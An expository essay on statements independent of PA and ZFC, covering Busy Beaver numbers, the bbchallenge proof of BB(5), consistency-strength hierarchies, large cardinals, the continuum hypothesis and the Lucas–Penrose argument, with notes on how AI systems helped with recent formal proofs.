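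Paris and Leo Harrington had found the first example of this kind in 1977. In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Frank Ramsey's theorem generalises this to larger groups, to more than two kinds of relationship, and to relationships that involve more than two people at a time. PA proves Ramsey's theorem for finite groups. Paris and Harrington numbered the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and required the subgroup whose relationships are all of one kind to have at least as many members as its lowest number. PA does not prove this strengthened theorem. Golshani notes that it is equivalent to a form of consistency for PA, namely that PA proves no false Σ1 statement.

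Both theorems are provable in ZFC and in Lean, so neither is beyond an AI mathematician that uses the standard axioms. But they show that a statement about finite objects can need stronger axioms than seem natural for its subject, even when it doesn't mention proofs or machines.

### A Π1 statement that is independent must be true

Suppose a Π1 statement is independent of PA. If it were false, it would fail for some number, and a program could confirm the failure in finitely many steps. PA can prove the result of any such calculation, so PA would refute the statement, and it would not be independent. The statement is therefore true. The argument also works for ZFC, and for theories much weaker than PA, as long as they can prove the results of such calculations.

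Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 statement, so a proof that PA neither proves nor refutes it would also prove the conjecture, using axioms beyond PA. Aaronson points out that the hero of Apostolos Doxiadis's novel *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture* misses this while wondering whether the conjecture is independent. A proof of independence from ZFC would take the form "if ZFC is consistent, it does not settle Goldbach's conjecture", and anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent would then have to conclude that the conjecture is true.

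Goldbach's conjecture could be true and have no proof in ZFC, and in that case we might never find out. But no AI system could correctly report that it had proved the conjecture independent of ZFC and that its truth remained unknown.

This reasoning does not extend to Π2 statements such as the twin prime conjecture. If there were a largest pair of twin primes, no finite calculation would reveal that it was the largest, so the conjecture could be both false and independent. Aaronson notes that strengthening the conjecture can turn it into a Π1 statement, for example by requiring at least log log log n twin primes below n.

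### Why forcing does not reach arithmetic

Forcing has produced most of the known natural examples of independence from ZFC, but it cannot produce one in arithmetic. It can add new sets of whole numbers to a model of set theory, but no new whole numbers. In an arithmetical statement, such as a Π1 or Π2 statement, "every" and "some" range only over whole numbers, so the statement is true in the enlarged model if and only if it was true in the original.

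Gödel's L contains the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, and both the ZFC axioms and the continuum hypothesis hold in L. Suppose someone uses the continuum hypothesis to prove a theorem of number theory. The theorem then holds in L, and since it is only about whole numbers, it also holds in the full universe. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so the theorem can be proved without the continuum hypothesis.

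Joseph Shoenfield proved a stronger result in 1961, now known as Shoenfield absoluteness. It also covers statements of the form "for every real number x there is a real number y such that an arithmetical relation holds between them", along with their negations. These statements keep the same truth value in L and in every extension that forcing produces.

Gödel showed that independent statements exist in arithmetic, but the known ways of finding them differ from forcing. The axiom that every set belongs to L settles the continuum hypothesis when added to ZFC, but Golshani's tiling statement, for a suitable choice of tiles, remains independent. The set theorist Saharon Shelah has asked for an analogue of forcing that would show that reasonable arithmetical statements are independent of PA. Golshani discusses one candidate, a method of Shelah's own, but says it does not yet do this.

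### Could P versus NP be independent?

P versus NP is an arithmetical question, so forcing cannot show that it is independent of the standard axioms. To state it arithmetically, it is enough to consider one NP problem, SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of true and false for its variables. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is therefore the Π2 statement that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is a formula on which the program fails to give the right answer in time.

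Aaronson argues in his survey that P versus NP has a definite answer even if nobody can prove it. He describes a game in which we propose a fast algorithm for SAT, an all-knowing wizard replies with a formula on which it fails, we propose another algorithm, and so on. The game goes on forever if and only if P ≠ NP. Aaronson is less sure that the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer, because it is about arbitrary sets of real numbers and we cannot describe any physical process that would search through them all. In a later blog post, *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, he rejects a comparison between P versus NP and Euclid's parallel postulate, which holds in some geometries and not in others, because it is unclear what an equally valid arithmetic with a prime between 24 and 28 would be.

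Several researchers have shown that weak theories cannot settle the question. For example, Alexander Razborov proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that the theory S¹₂ does not prove that some NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size. But Aaronson points out that S¹₂ cannot formalise Claude Shannon's counting argument either. Shannon showed that most functions need large circuits because there are far more functions than small circuits. If a theory is too weak for that argument, we learn little from its failure to prove a much deeper statement.

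In 1991, Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi strengthened Peano arithmetic (PA) by adding every true Π1 statement as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, so nobody could use the theory in practice. But apart from Gödel's, the known methods of showing that PA does not prove a statement also work for this stronger theory. For example, Goodstein's theorem remains unprovable in it.

Suppose that P ≠ NP, and let T be the theory obtained by adding every true Π1 statement to PA. List all the polynomial-time programs, and let R(i) be the input length by which each of the first i programs has made a mistake on SAT. If R grows no faster than some function g that PA proves to be defined everywhere, then "for every i, program i makes a mistake on some input of length at most g(i)" is a true Π1 statement. This statement is an axiom of T and implies P ≠ NP, so T proves P ≠ NP. Therefore, if T does not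 prove P ≠ NP, R grows faster than every such g.

In that case, some programs near the start of the list would give correct answers on all inputs up to an enormous length. Ben-David and Halevi used this to construct an algorithm that, on infinitely many very long ranges of input length n, solves SAT in about n^α(n) steps. The function α, the inverse of the Ackermann function, grows so slowly that it does not exceed 4 for any input we could ever store. A proof by known methods that PA does not settle P versus NP would therefore yield a SAT algorithm much faster than most specialists believe possible. Urquhart (2008), in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, emphasises that the result is about techniques based on the growth of functions. P versus NP could still be independent of PA, even if those techniques cannot prove it.

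In 2003, Aaronson concluded that we may be unable to prove P ≠ NP and also unable to prove that we can't. In *P ?= NP* (2017), he argued that it is reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is both true and provable. The 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP gives that conjecture some support, since it settled the closest algebraic analogue of P versus NP.

### How often mathematicians meet independence

*Erdős problems in the AI era* gives a rough measure of how common such statements are. On 17 October 2026, the site that lists Paul Erdős's problems classified 3 of 1,221 as independent of ZFC, 3 as not provable in ZFC, and 6 as not disprovable in ZFC. Together these are about one percent of the problems, even though Erdős asked many questions about infinite sets, where independence is most common.

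The logician Harvey Friedman has worked for decades to show that independence is not confined to such questions. He looks for natural, concrete statements, about finite objects or rational numbers, that need axioms beyond the usual ones, sometimes the very strong axioms about infinite sets known as large cardinals. *Can We Prove Better Independence Theorems?* (2013) describes new short proofs, by Friedman and Florian Pelupessy, that PA does not settle the Paris–Harrington theorem or a similar 2010 statement of Friedman's. The post also mentions "phase transitions", in which a slight change in a parameter turns a provable statement into an independent one, so independent statements may lie close to theorems that mathematicians use every day.

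Most mathematicians would say that they rarely or never run into statements independent of the standard axioms, and that logicians designed the concrete examples to be independent. The history of Π1 examples partly supports this view. Friedman and Harrington asked for a natural true Π1 statement that PA does not prove. Golshani recounts that Shelah claimed one in the 1980s, that David Valderrama Hernández found a gap in the argument in 2021, and that it is not clear whether the suggested repair works. Friedman proposed a solution in 2014. Golshani's own example is Π1 but hardly natural, because Rosser's statement is built into its tiles.

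The count of Erdős problems is weaker evidence about number theory than it looks, because we can detect independence in set theory by forcing but have no comparable method for arithmetic. Some open problems in arithmetic could therefore be independent without anyone being able to tell. The problems that AI solved in 2026 do not settle whether the remaining ones are independent, since a problem solved by proof is one that the axioms decide. But each famous problem solved this way is one fewer candidate for independence, and no well-known conjecture in number theory has yet been shown to be independent of ZFC. On present evidence, independence is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an AI system working on the questions number theorists ask, but it is a common obstacle in set theory and the parts of algebra and analysis that depend on it.

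### Independence results found with AI

AI systems already help to prove independence in those fields. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies a learner that sees only positive examples of an unknown set and must choose, from a given list, a set that nearly matches it. The list contains every set with a single member, and every set formed by adding one extra point, or marker, to a huge collection A. The markers come from an infinite supply b₁, b₂, b₃, …. Once the learner has seen two different members of A, it must guess the marker. A learner that picks at random from enough markers does well, because it seldom picks any particular wrong one. A learner that cannot use randomness must make its choice depend on the examples.

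The proof that this can fail uses a theorem of Erdős and Richard Rado, which GPT-6-Pro suggested. If A is large enough, it has an infinite subset on which the learner makes the same choice for every sample of a given size with no repeated members. If the learner always chooses b₇, say, we can make b₇ a wrong answer that counts heavily against it. If it always chooses a set with a single member, it misses most of A. When A has size ℵω, the first size above every ℵₙ with n finite, whether it is large enough depends on the model of ZFC, so a successful learner without randomness exists in some models but not in others. The effect disappears for smaller collections, including every countable one and therefore any data set a computer could hold. For these collections, Ben-David and colleagues prove in ZFC exactly when such a learner exists.

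Set theorists have also used AI for longer and more technical forcing arguments. In *Global Σ-separation and fixed-level Π-uniformization in forcing extensions of L* (2026), Stefan Hoffelner writes that he found the first cases of his result alone, but the higher ones would have been out of his reach for at least a year or two without GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In *Order-preserving maps of the Turing degrees* (2026), the author planned the proof that two theories are either both consistent or both inconsistent, and ChatGPT filled in technical details.

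## Busy Beaver numbers: how small an unsettled question can be

Gödel's statement G and Golshani's statement about tiles are both very long when written out in full, which raises the question of whether a short statement can also be independent. One way to measure a statement's size is to find the smallest Turing machine that encodes it. Every Π1 statement is equivalent to the claim that a certain machine never stops, because a machine can test one number after another and stop at the first counterexample.

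In 1962 Tibor Radó turned this into a game, the busy beaver. Each square of the tape holds 0 or 1, and at the start they all hold 0. At any moment the machine is in one of n states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, or tell it to stop. Here is a machine with two states:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
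|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | stop |

Starting in state A, this machine writes four 1s and stops at its sixth step. No two-state machine that stops runs longer, so BB(2) = 6. In general, BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. The other known values are BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870.

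### Why no program or theory gives all the values

If we knew BB(n), we could tell whether any n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is undecidable.

In fact, BB eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. Let f be such a function, and suppose that f never decreases. (If it does, we can replace f(n) with the largest value of f up to n.)

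1. Some machine with a fixed number of states, c, turns a row of k 1s into a row of f(2k + 1) + 1 of them, for every k.
2. Another machine with k states prints k 1s on a blank tape, one for each state.
3. Running the second machine and then the first takes k + c states. Each step writes at most one 1, so the combined machine takes more than f(2k + 1) steps before it stops.
4. Once k is at least c, the combined machine has at most 2k states. BB(2k) and BB(2k + 1) are then both greater than f(2k + 1), which is at least f(2k).

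So BB(n) is greater than f(n) for every n from 2c onwards.

A consistent theory such as ZFC can also prove only finitely many values of BB. Let Z be a machine with N states that checks one text after another and stops if it finds a ZFC proof that 0 = 1. Suppose that ZFC is consistent and proves BB(N) = b for some number b. Because ZFC is consistent, Z is still running after b steps, and ZFC can prove this by simulating those steps. Combined with BB(N) = b, this would let ZFC prove that Z never stops and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The same holds for every number above N, because we can give Z extra states that it never uses.

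*Logical independence*, a page on the online research group bbchallenge's BusyBeaverWiki, mentions a consequence that Oscar Cunningham noticed. Peano arithmetic is much weaker than ZFC, but it would prove that ZFC is consistent if we added the true value of BB(N) as an axiom.

### How bbchallenge settled five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record requires showing that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. Tristan Stérin founded bbchallenge in 2022 to look for a proof, and its contributors, most of whom had no academic post, completed one in 2024.

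*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. A five-state machine's table has ten entries with 21 options each, which gives about 16.7 trillion machines. Many differ only in the names of their states or in entries they never use, so the proof starts from an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and then considers each way of filling it. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

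The proof runs these machines through a series of programs called *deciders*, each of which can settle certain kinds of machine. Some deciders look for loops, including patterns that repeat further along the tape. Most of the others look for a set of configurations, each consisting of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state. The set must include the starting configuration but none in which the machine stops, and one step from any member must lead to another member. A machine with such a set never stops. The set may also contain configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it easier to describe. Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, used a method of this kind in 2003, and an improved version settled more than 99.87% of the machines that were not loops.

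Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The group regarded Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 as the two hardest. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that Skelet #17 never stops by describing its tape as a list of whole numbers and studying the rules that turn each list into the next.

An anonymous contributor called mxdys completed the proof by combining the group's results with new and improved deciders in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean and since renamed Rocq. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct and then runs them on all the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

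AI systems can now do much of this formal work. Blanchard and colleagues reported that AI had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof for four states. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of all 260 lemmas. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, except for the arguments about Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, which followed within two weeks.

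### Six states and Antihydra

The notation 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. In 2022 the best lower bound for BB(6) was a tower of fifteen tens, as Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps before halting. In this expression, a tower of eight tens gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third.

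Of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines to consider, 608 were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). The newsletter's count at the start of February was 1,314. Part of this progress is due to AI. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in August mxdys used a language model to produce proofs about 20 machines, along with 32 other Rocq proofs. Most of the proofs about the 20 machines were still under review at the end of the month. In September the list shrank from 999 machines to 797, and AI solvers were a large factor, according to that month's issue of the newsletter.

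The best-known of the remaining machines is Antihydra. It generates a sequence that starts with 8, multiplying by 3/2 at each step and rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

Antihydra stops if and only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If we keep a score that starts at zero, adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd one, the machine stops when the score falls below zero.

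If each number were independently even or odd with equal probability, the score would rise by half a point per step on average. Let p be the probability that the score ever falls below its present value. Either the next number is odd and the score falls at once, or the next number is even and the score later has to fall by three. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, and the relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. A fall of m points has probability pᵐ. From the stage that simulations have reached, the score would have to fall by 1,073,720,885 points, which has a probability of less than 10^−224,000,000 under this assumption.

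This is a good reason to believe that Antihydra never stops, but it is not a proof. Nothing in the sequence is random, and similar estimates have been wrong about other machines. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that this always leads to 1 eventually. Members of bbchallenge call machines whose halting depends on such questions *cryptids*.

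Some cryptids probably stop, but only after far too many steps to simulate directly. Antihydra probably runs forever, and the claim that it does is a Π1 statement. A proof that ZFC cannot settle this claim would therefore show that it is true, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

A machine is called a cryptid when it resembles a known hard problem, even if nobody has proved that it is hard. When bbchallenge discussed the term in August 2026, Shawn Ligocki noted that the only widely accepted examples involved Collatz-like randomness. Predictions in this area have a poor record. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady's prediction about five states was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues knowingly follow this tradition by predicting that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

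### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson set out to find how few states a machine like Z could have. They wrote a program in Laconic, a language built for the purpose, and compiled it into a Turing machine with 7,910 states. The machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman, rather than searching through ZFC proofs, which they expected to take too many states (bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives the background). According to Friedman, the statement is independent of a theory stronger than ZFC, but he has not published a proof.

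Within weeks Stefan O'Rear showed that a direct search needs far fewer states. His machine and its successors represent formulas as numbers, derive theorems from the axioms one after another, and stop if they reach a contradiction. Programmers have saved states by using more compact encodings and leaving out axioms that cannot affect the result. They omit the axiom of choice because, by Shoenfield's theorem, if ZFC proves that a machine never stops, then ZF (ZFC without that axiom) proves it too. Andrew Wade also dropped the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves, since ZF is consistent if and only if the remaining axioms are.

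BusyBeaverWiki lists these records, among others:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
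| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Claude helped to formalise the last three in Rocq. In November another contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer, 2026). The machine does not break the record for ZFC, because ZFC proves that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine never stops.

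### Between 6 states and 215

The first Busy Beaver number that ZFC cannot determine is therefore somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). The upper bound mainly reflects how compactly people and AI systems have encoded a search for contradictions. It halved in October 2026 without anyone learning more about what ZFC can prove. The true threshold could be much lower. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot determine BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine BB(10). But if a small machine wasn't designed to search for contradictions, nobody has a method for showing that ZFC cannot settle whether it halts, for the same reason that nobody can show this kind of independence for Goldbach's conjecture.

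Ordinary difficulty begins at far fewer states, with six-state machines such as Antihydra. Fifteen states are enough to encode a conjecture of Erdős that every power of 2 above 256 has a digit 2 when written in base 3, and 25 are enough for Goldbach's conjecture. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* reported a 5,372-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis in 2016, and Joseph Shunia described one with 120 states in September 2026. Two months later, the proof of the hypothesis showed that both machines run forever. A machine can therefore be well within the size range where independence is possible, and go unsettled for a long time, without its halting being independent.

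None of this shows how often independence affects research. To determine BB(6), one has to settle every six-state machine, so a single extremely hard machine is enough to block the result. Mathematicians working on other problems can publish a special case if they can't solve the general one. Most six-state machines also lack the related theory that a conjecture usually has, since people found them by going through a list.

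The 215-state machine isn't a typical problem either, because its designers built it so that the question of whether it stops is independent of ZFC. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent already believes that the machine will never stop.

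## Adding axioms to settle what ZFC cannot

A mathematician who adds the consistency of ZFC as an axiom can prove that the 215-state machine never stops, and can then repeat the step with the enlarged theory. Starting from any theory T(0) that we trust, such as PA or ZFC, we get a sequence of stronger theories:

- T(1) is T(0) with the extra axiom that T(0) is consistent, T(2) is T(1) with the extra axiom that T(1) is consistent, and so on.
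- T(ω) has all the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2), ….
- T(ω + 1) is T(ω) with the extra axiom that T(ω) is consistent.

Anyone who accepts T(0) because its axioms seem true has the same reason to accept the later theories, and a computer can add the new axioms as easily as a person can.

### Turing's and Feferman's completeness theorems

In 1939 Turing showed that this process yields a proof of every true Π1 statement by stage ω + 1. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some version of T(ω + 1) proves it, even when T(0) is only PA.

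The difficulty lies in the words "some version". T(ω) has infinitely many axioms, so a statement that it is consistent has to refer to a program that lists them, and many different programs produce the same list. Suppose we want to prove that every number has a property P, which a program can check. A simplified form of Turing's trick works as follows:

1. We write a program that lists the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, and tests P on one more number before each stage.
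2. If P ever fails, the program adds 0 = 1 to the list.
3. T(ω + 1) has the axiom that the program's list is consistent.
4. T(ω + 1) can prove that a failure of P would put a contradiction on the list. It therefore proves that P never fails.

If P never fails, the program lists exactly the axioms of T(ω). But we can't know this unless we already know that P never fails. Walsh points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) that the proof doesn't use the consistency statements from the earlier stages. Turing said his theorem was "of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would be assuming that result when choosing the program.

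Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, describe a similar trick of Kreisel's. He keeps the whole numbers in their usual order, except that he reverses all those after the first failure of P. The order is unchanged if P never fails, but otherwise it contains an infinite descending sequence, which makes induction along it invalid. Assuming that induction works along this order therefore amounts to assuming that P never fails. By contrast, Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent by using induction along an ordering whose length is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. We can understand why that ordering has no infinite descending sequence without first deciding whether PA is consistent. Logicians can usually tell natural orderings from rigged ones, but nobody has found a general definition of the difference.

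Adding consistency statements isn't enough for Π2 statements such as the twin prime conjecture. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger kind of axiom, *uniform reflection*: for every number n, if T proves that n has a given property, then n has it. He showed that we can prove any true statement of arithmetic by repeatedly adding such axioms to PA. In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger worked out how many stages this takes. If the twin prime conjecture is true, stages arranged in an ordering of length ω + 1 are enough to prove it.

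In Feferman's proof, the choice of ordering also encodes the answers, but in a more complicated way. Some single routes through the stages eventually prove every arithmetical truth, but Walsh notes that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves. A superhuman AI could go through the stages much faster than we can, but it would need some other way to know which route was sound. If it followed one fixed program, Gödel's first theorem would apply to everything it proved.

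None of these axioms can settle the continuum hypothesis. They are statements about whole numbers, so any that are true also hold in L and in the structures Cohen built by forcing.

### Large cardinals

For questions about infinite sets, set theorists turn to *large cardinal axioms*, which assert that infinite sets of certain enormous sizes exist. One of the weakest is that an *inaccessible* cardinal exists. An uncountable size κ is inaccessible if we cannot reach it by forming the set of all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than κ smaller sets. If we build sets in stages from the empty set, those that appear before stage κ satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal therefore implies that ZFC is consistent, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists.

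Stronger axioms assert the existence of measurable cardinals, Woodin cardinals and many others. Logicians compare two theories by asking whether the consistency of one implies the consistency of the other. Some pairs cannot be compared this way, but Walsh says all known examples rely on self-reference or other logical tricks. The theories that mathematicians have proposed for other reasons seem to form a single line from weaker to stronger. Nobody knows why, and Walsh quotes a paper that calls this "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics".

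Two theories can contradict each other about infinite sets while the stronger one still proves everything about whole numbers that the weaker one does. The set theorist John Steel has observed that all known natural extensions of ZFC agree about arithmetic. If he is right, an AI system that adopts stronger and stronger natural axioms does not risk proving theorems about primes that conflict with those it would have proved from other natural axioms.

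In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022), Hamkins disputes that the hierarchy of consistency strength is linear. He constructs incomparable theories from programs that list familiar axioms cautiously, for example by stopping if they find a contradiction, and argues that these theories are natural or nearly so. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022) reports that he also suspects confirmation bias. Set theorists usually compare two axioms by using a structure that satisfies one to build a structure that satisfies the other. When this works, the axioms are comparable, so the method would seldom reveal an incomparable pair.

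Large cardinals have settled some questions that ZFC leaves open. One concerns the *projective sets*, which are built from simple regions of space by repeatedly taking shadows and complements. ZFC does not settle whether all of them have a well-defined length, area or volume. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel proved that if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, then every projective set is "determined". This means that if two players take turns choosing the digits of an infinite sequence, and the first player wins when the sequence lies in the set, then one of them has a winning strategy. Determinacy was already known to imply that projective sets have well-defined sizes.

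Set theorists had studied these games for years without thinking of large cardinals, so the connection gave them more confidence in both. They call this kind of support *extrinsic* because it comes from an axiom's consequences, whereas intrinsic support comes from the idea of a set itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* calls the case for axioms at this level the strongest current example of extrinsic justification.

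Such evidence can fall short of showing that an axiom is true. Barton (2017) argues in *Large cardinals and the iterative conception of set* that some ways of making the universe of sets as rich as possible would make large cardinal axioms consistent but false. However, a Π1 statement such as Goldbach's conjecture is true if a consistent theory of this kind proves it, because if the conjecture were false, the theory could also verify a counterexample and would be inconsistent. So a proof of Goldbach's conjecture from large cardinal axioms should convince anyone who believes the axioms are consistent, even if they doubt that large cardinals exist.

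These axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing with a collection of conditions much smaller than a large cardinal leaves the cardinal's special properties intact. Forcing with such a collection can make the hypothesis true or false. So if ZFC with one of the usual large cardinal axioms is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis.

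### Does the continuum hypothesis have an answer?

Blue observes in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?* that many mathematicians now treat the problem as a question "merely" for philosophy. Some set theorists still hope to solve it with a new axiom. Assuming that every set belongs to Gödel's L would make the continuum hypothesis true, but L is too small to contain a measurable cardinal. Hugh Woodin is looking for an "ultimate L", which would have a similarly clear structure and allow all the known large cardinals that are consistent with the axiom of choice. The axiom that every set belongs to ultimate L would make the continuum hypothesis true and settle essentially every other question that forcing has shown to be independent. Woodin warned in *Towards an ultimate version of L* that the evidence for such a structure might be "simply a prelude to a refutation".

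Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) describes two new kinds of infinity, studied by Juan Aguilera and others, that could undermine this plan. If one of them is consistent with certain other large cardinals, a central conjecture of Woodin's programme is false.

The main rivals to Woodin's proposal are *forcing axioms*. Roughly, these axioms mean that if forcing could add an object of a certain kind, such an object already exists. The strongest of them imply that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, so the continuum hypothesis is false. Asperó and Schindler (2025), in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*, describe a revival of interest in the continuum problem, partly due to these axioms. In 2021 the two proved that one forcing axiom implies another axiom, which Woodin had proposed for different reasons before he came to favour ultimate L. According to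 Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians*, ultimate L may have few consequences for traditional branches of mathematics.

Hamkins thinks that looking for the right axiom is a mistake. He holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He regards our detailed knowledge of how to move between them as the answer to whether the hypothesis is true. If someone proposed an axiom that seemed obviously true and settled the hypothesis, he argues, we would start to doubt the axiom, because we already know good universes in which the axiom fails. Supporters of a single universe can reply that we understand those alternatives only as constructions inside that universe.

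Feferman doubted that the continuum hypothesis is a definite question. He thought that our idea of the whole numbers is clear, but that our idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too vague to give every statement about such sets a truth value. He made this more precise with a theory that assumes "P or not P" when P is about members of given sets, but not when P is about all sets. He conjectured that this theory, even with the real numbers as one of its given sets, does not prove "the continuum hypothesis is either true or false", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. This doesn't show that the question is indefinite, since anyone who finds the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers clear will reject the theory's restriction. But if Feferman was right that the question is indefinite, even an unlimited ability to find proofs would not reveal an answer.

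### The Lucas–Penrose argument

If choosing axioms takes insight, perhaps people can do something here that no computer can. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows this, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. In outline:

1. Suppose that some machine F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
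2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel statement, G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Hilary Putnam replied that the third step is unjustified. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a machine as complicated as a human brain. We can't rely on a feeling of certainty either. Gottlob Frege spent years basing arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction.

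Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones. Penrose's own conclusion in 1994 was similar. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes him as saying that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound argument" to find mathematical truth. This would be true if they used an unsound or unknowable procedure, not only if they used a non-mechanical one.

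Penrose had a second argument, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Suppose I am the formal system F, and add this assumption to F to get a stronger system, F′. Since I trust my own reasoning, I conclude that F′ is sound and that its Gödel statement is true. But F′ does not prove that statement, so I cannot be F. David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning to be sound. By a version of Gödel's second theorem for reasoners, anyone who meets some modest conditions and is certain of their own consistency is inconsistent, whether or not they are a machine. So we can reject that assumption and keep the idea that we are machines.

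*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find these arguments unconvincing, though they disagree about where they fail. Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetic questions we cannot solve (*The Code of Mathematics* discusses his reasoning). He hoped the first was true, but his theorem does not show it.

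Turing suggested that we stop requiring machines to be infallible. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) similarly argues that mathematicians choose new axioms by a fallible process that a machine could also carry out. An AI system can propose an axiom, study its consequences and withdraw it if they look wrong, as set theorists do. Mathematicians decide which axioms to accept as standard, but this is a convention, and nothing in Gödel's theorems gives people an advantage over AI in choosing axioms.

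### What a better mathematician could contribute

AI has already found new connections between axioms. Under the Partition Principle, a set split into parts never has more parts than members. The axiom of choice implies this, because it lets us pick one member from each part. Whether the principle also implies the axiom of choice was open for over a century. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it does not, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Karagila, a specialist in this area, declined to work through the paper because he found it so badly written (*OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, 2026). The result includes a large Lean formalisation, but set theorists will need a clearer account before they can learn much from the method.

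In November GPT-6 Astra found a way to translate New Foundations, an alternative set theory, into a variant that allows objects other than the empty set to have no members. According to theHigherGeometer, the translation was new and Claude Fable 5.2 converted the argument into Lean. The translation gives a new proof that New Foundations is consistent if the variant, with an axiom of infinity, is consistent. A better mathematician could probably find many such results, and also work out consequences of proposed axioms that would make us more or less willing to accept those axioms.

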